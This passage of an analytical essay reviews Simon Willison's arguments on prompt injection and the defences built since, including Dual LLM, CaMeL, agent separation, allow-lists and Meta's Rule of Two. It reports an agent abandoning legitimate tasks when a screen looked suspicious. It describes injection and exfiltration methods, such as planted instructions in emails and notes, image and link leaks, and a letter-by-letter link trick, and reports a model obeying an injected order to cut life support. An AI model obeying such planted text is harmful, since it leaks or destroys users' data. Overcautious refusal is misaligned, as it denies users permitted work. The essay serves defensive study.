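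The studies used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so the rows are not comparable with each other. But within each row, a system that looked almost secure against one set of attacks did much worse against another. This supports Willison's view more strongly than his own arithmetic does, since he assumed that the 99% figure was correct.

Defenders can respond to a new attack once they know about it. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained existing detectors on examples of delayed instructions, which cut the attacks' success rate from 34.3% to about 8%. Their own detector cut the rate to 3%, but they warned that they had not hardened it against attackers who adapt.

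Some alarmingly high attack success rates come from faulty measurement. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined recorded runs from one widely used kind of test. The scoring software counted an attack as successful whenever the assistant used the tool the attacker wanted, even for a legitimate purpose. As a result, it reported a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem.

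### Whether the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Both the name "prompt injection" and Willison's argument about 99% rely on the comparison with SQL injection. David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he wrote in December 2025 that many experienced web developers hear the name and assume the two problems have similar solutions.

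David C described a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy because, unlike a database, it cannot keep commands separate from data. He meant that developers can make it harder to trick, but probably never impossible. He advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, distrust any product that promises to stop attacks, and avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

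This is a criticism of the name more than of Willison's position. He had given up on a simple fix by April 2023, and he told the webinar that developers would sometimes have to refuse to build what people asked for. But the criticism also exposes a problem with his standard. Demanding 100% made sense for SQL injection because developers could achieve it. If no defence against prompt injection can achieve it, then every defence fails the standard, and the standard no longer helps a developer choose between one that stops half of all attacks and one that stops 99.9%.

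Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement is information, not an instruction, and the assistant needs it to do its job. If the assistant ignores all such statements, it will block honest requests, but if it believes them all, it can be tricked into processing a refund that nobody approved. Two detectors that looked only at the emails could barely distinguish false claims of authority from ordinary requests, and one did slightly worse than chance.

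Willison presents this as an informal argument, and it depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim independently. An assistant that could look up the approval in the company's records would avoid the dilemma in this case, but then the protection would come from the records, and a filter on the email would add little.

### Partial protection and better models

The most natural objection to Willison is that all practical security is imperfect. Companies combine measures that each sometimes fail, such as spam filters and locks. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But filters built on similar models may well fail on the same text, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks.

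Willison answered the argument for layers in October 2025, when OpenAI released Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can act for the user. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, described overlapping protections but conceded that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would devote considerable resources to it. Willison replied that he did not find guardrails credible because attackers would be so persistent, and that talk of defence in depth might create a false sense of security. He praised OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. Such monitoring weakens the second step of his argument, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may be noticed before one succeeds.

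The value of a partial defence depends on the attacker. If a criminal sends the same email to 100,000 assistants, cutting its success rate from 20% to 1% reduces the number of victims from 20,000 to 1,000. The "failing grade" does not account for this large benefit. An attacker who wants one particular company's files can keep changing the email, so the same improvement may only delay them. Willison was thinking mainly of this determined attacker, and his standard is reasonable for an assistant with access to valuable secrets but too strict for many others.

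Models have also become much harder to fool. An early attempt to train them to resist came in November 2023, when Anthropic added system prompts to Claude 2.1 and promised that the model would follow them more closely than text that came after them. Willison thought it was a serious warning sign that the documentation still told developers to join everything into one string with special phrases between the parts. He was right that this offered no guarantee, but training has since worked better than his 2023 writing suggested it would.

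OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one such contest, with 41 scenarios designed with the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

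Astra's 99.79% is better than the filter Willison imagined, but 8.5% after 15 attempts is still a substantial risk for anyone whose assistant can move money. The attacks were also a fixed set from contests held months before the model's release, so an attacker who adapted to Astra might succeed more often.

Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and said Anthropic had reported the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found that in a simulated spacecraft emergency, GPT-6 almost never obeyed an injected instruction to shut down life support, while Grok 4.7 obeyed in every trial when the instruction appeared to come from a trusted source.

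Models that resist prompt injection in familiar settings may not resist it in new ones. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), models from the GPT-6 family controlled robots, and injections hidden in emails, supplier updates and driver output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the samples were probably very small.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing to work. *Conartist* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often abandoned the user's task when the screen looked suspicious. It completed only 41.67% of legitimate tasks overall and none when the attack was obvious, so an obvious attack would have been enough to stop the assistant from working.

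## What Willison advised developers to build, and to refuse to build

Willison had no fix for prompt injection, so he advised developers on how to build without one. Over 2023, his emphasis moved from helping users notice attacks to designing assistants that stay safe even if an attack goes undetected.

### Visible prompts and confirmation

In the April post, Willison asked the makers of assistants to show users the full prompts they assemble. Bing and Bard did not display the text they took from search results, so users could not tell which parts of an answer came from a web page. A visible prompt would expose instructions hidden in a web page as white text. Willison thought this would give him a small chance of spotting an attack and reporting it, though most people have less chance because they don't know what an attack looks like.

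He also urged readers to ask anyone demonstrating an LLM application how it accounts for prompt injection. The question raises awareness, but a developer can answer it just by naming a filter.

Willison's third suggestion was that an assistant should ask before doing anything dangerous, for example by showing the user an email before sending it. Eleven days later, in the Dual LLM post, he still called human approval the best defence available, but he expected it to fail badly. People want an assistant to remove tedium, and if it asks them to approve everything, they will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

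Later evidence supports him. Willison (2026) reported in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid developers. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants who had to approve actions one by one accepted 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond their task. Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that many requests show a command without explaining what it will do to the user's files, so even a careful user cannot judge it.

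The wording of an approval also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used computer-checked proofs to study when injections can leak data. In one example, Alice approves a reply to an email, and her assistant treats this as permission to send one message. An injected instruction can then make the assistant send her private data instead of her reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the assistant cannot send anything else. Willison's suggestion to show the email is therefore better than a general request to allow sending, provided that Alice reads it and the software sends exactly what she saw.

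In April 2023, Willison also considered letting software approve low-risk actions automatically. The idea made him nervous because attackers look for the unusual cases that a statistical system misjudges. Anthropic now offers something close to this in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets most actions proceed without asking the user and became the default on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 injections against three of its models in this mode, and none succeeded.

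Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like a routine step in running a program's tests.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison's Dual LLM pattern uses two language models with ordinary software between them, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but is never given untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content but has no tools, and Willison expected it to "go rogue at any moment". The ordinary software, which he called the controller, runs the tools and stores untrusted text under names such as `$VAR1`.

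If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email but does not show it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the text of the email and sends it to the quarantined model.
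6. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`.
7. The privileged model, which knows only that the summary is ready, asks the controller to display `$VAR2`.
8. The controller shows the summary to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the quarantined model might try to follow it but cannot delete anything. The privileged model, which could delete the mailbox, never receives the instruction. However, the attacker can still make the summary false.

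The protection fails if the controller passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because that text could contain the attack. Willison allowed an exception for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Looser limits may not be enough. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reviewed a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The researchers suggested letting a coding agent see function names from untrusted documentation if each was at most 30 characters long. Willison wondered whether an attacker could do damage with a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which spells out a command for deleting files.

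Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also makes the assistant less useful. The privileged model could add a summary of a colleague's email to a to-do list without seeing the summary's text, but it could not read the email and work out what to do next.

Users also remain a weak point. A user might paste malicious text into a request, which the privileged model trusts, or fall for one of the copy-and-paste tricks that Willison imagined. He made an exception to his distrust of AI detectors for those tricks, because a detector that only warns users about suspicious copying can be overcautious and do little harm.

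### CaMeL and the cost of tracking data

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described a flaw that Willison had missed and proposed a remedy, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explained the flaw with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An instruction hidden in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address, so the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

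In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, so an email address taken from the notes keeps the notes' tags. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. A rule might let the assistant email known addresses freely but require the user's approval for any other.

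Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on more AI, since conventional software makes the final check. His main worry was that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, which he still had trouble thinking through after two decades of involvement in application security. Asking users for approval also causes the fatigue he had warned about in 2023.

CaMeL's security greatly reduces the number of tasks it completes. Researchers often measure this reduction with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on it, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar rate for AgentDojo's Slack messaging tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its rules switched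 on.

The rules can also do more harm than good. *SPA* (2026) tested a related design that plans before it reads untrusted content. Planning first stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Adding rules about data stopped those four but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Such rules always block some tasks, because the user wants the assistant to read an untrusted file and act on its contents.

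The design is harder to apply to an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because each step normally depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. The assistant retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but could steer the assistant down the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

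CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, a second summarised the results, and a third received the summary as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. CaMeL protected each agent individually, but nothing marked part of the third agent's request as coming from an untrusted source.

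Willison had warned in April 2023 about feeding one model's output into another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the flaw by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none succeeded with the separate channels. The flaw is real but made little difference in those tests. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

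### Separating the reader from the actor in OpenClaw

A simpler division of labour also stopped nearly all attacks in a March 2026 test. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) took 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in Microsoft's prompt injection contest and sent them to a single OpenClaw agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 (2.83%) made the agent send an unauthorised email. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 attacks on three other designs.

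In two of the designs, a reading agent summarised the emails and could do nothing except store the summary. An acting agent could send email but saw only the summary. Two designs also required the summary to follow a fixed format, with separate fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 of 649 | 100% |
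| One agent, fixed format | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, fixed format | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Separating the agents helped far more than the fixed format did. This is encouraging for Willison's approach, because separation helped even though the design breaks his strictest rule by letting the acting agent read text written by a model that has seen the attack. In the full design, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected material, but it usually did no harm, perhaps because the summary removed the persuasive wording around it.

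The 100% in the first row reflects how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks, and some of those emails might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. Nobody had written the emails to survive a summary and a second agent, so an attacker who did so could do better. Cheng and Tsao also didn't measure how well the separated agents performed ordinary work.

### Limiting the blast radius

By December 2023, Willison was telling developers to assume that anyone who can get text into an assistant can trigger every action available to it, and then to limit the *blast radius*, the damage a successful attack can do. He later applied this to coding agents, which often need passwords for online services. He advised developers to give them only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

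Willison's priority for assistants that combine private data with untrusted content was to close every route by which data could leave. Links and images can both carry data to an attacker, so he recommended an allow-list, a short list of trusted sites that an assistant may link to or load images from.

An allow-list fails to protect data if attackers can use any site on it to collect that data. The attacks on Bard and Microsoft 365 Copilot went through approved services, and Willison has collected other examples. Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data. Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, so an injection could make it upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

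An attacker may not need to put the data in a single address. Anthropic stopped its Claude chatbot from opening addresses Claude had composed, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The website's records revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

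Stricter limits on outgoing requests leave fewer gaps for attackers to exploit. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts these requests. Willison liked it because it doesn't rely on a model to judge what is safe. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect against a determined attacker.

A developer can go further and remove tools once an assistant has read anything untrusted. Dongol proved that this prevents an injection from leaking anything the assistant would not have disclosed in its normal work. The proof requires the software to remove every tool an injection could use by the time the assistant first reads untrusted text, and never to restore them. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single action, and it doesn't cover harm that involves no leak, such as deleted files. The drawback is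 that an assistant without its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison wrote in his April 2023 rules that an assistant handling both private data and untrusted content must have no way to leak the data. He repeated the warning about private data and untrusted inputs in his November 2023 explainer. In June 2025, he named the full combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents data theft, and Willison usually recommends removing external communication because this reduces the assistant's usefulness the least.

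The name also helped him address a new audience. By 2025, users could assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Even a single tool for the programming site GitHub could provide all three parts, since it could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An email that makes Marvin delete its owner's mailbox requires no external communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, drew on Willison's idea and extended it to such attacks. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

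- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a booking. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could meet the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working without real private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after human approval. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision.

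Willison welcomed the rule but soon found a problem. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state "safe", although an agent with both can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't affect the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

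Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent, but developers still have to decide which systems are sensitive, and a wrong decision can leave an agent dangerous while it seems to comply. The rule also relies on human approval for the most powerful agents, where Willison's old objection applies. Meta acknowledged that a user might confirm a warning blindly.

Meta also suggested that an agent could browse the internet and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. Dongol's examples suggest this is safe only if the agent has no private data when it starts browsing, because an injection can otherwise send that data out before the agent loses that ability.

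### Where to draw the line

At the May 2023 webinar, Harrison Chase asked Willison where developers should draw the line, and whether even a simple chatbot needed protection. Willison called it "a big question" and did not say where the line should be. He warned that a chatbot without tools could still harm people, and cited a recent case in Belgium. He also warned that a web page might turn Bing into an "evil psychotherapist", and mentioned the theft of company documents.

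The trifecta and the Rule of Two give developers part of the answer Chase wanted, a way to identify dangerous combinations before writing code. But a chatbot with no private data and no power to act passes both tests, even if a web page can turn it against a vulnerable user. Meta said explicitly that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

Willison told the audience that developers who don't understand prompt injection are "doomed to implement it", and that understanding it would sometimes mean refusing to build what someone wanted. He hated being the developer who says no, but he thought refusing was important when nobody knew how to build the product safely.

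One developer's refusal does little when others will build the same thing. According to Willison's archive, OpenClaw gained more than 114,000 stars, or endorsements, on GitHub within two months. Large companies have also chosen to manage the risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* advised businesses to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its work within permitted limits. This is much closer to Willison's December advice to limit damage than to his May advice to say no.

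In an October 2025 talk, Willison said that he himself got enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, although the risks deeply concerned him.

He has also been inconsistent about what to ask of users. In his trifecta post, he told them to avoid dangerous combinations of tools themselves because the companies selling the models would not protect them. Four months later, he criticised OpenAI's Atlas browser for leaving security decisions to its users, which he called an "unfair burden". Both statements are reasonable, but together they put most of the responsibility on developers, who can remove a dangerous combination before a user encounters it.
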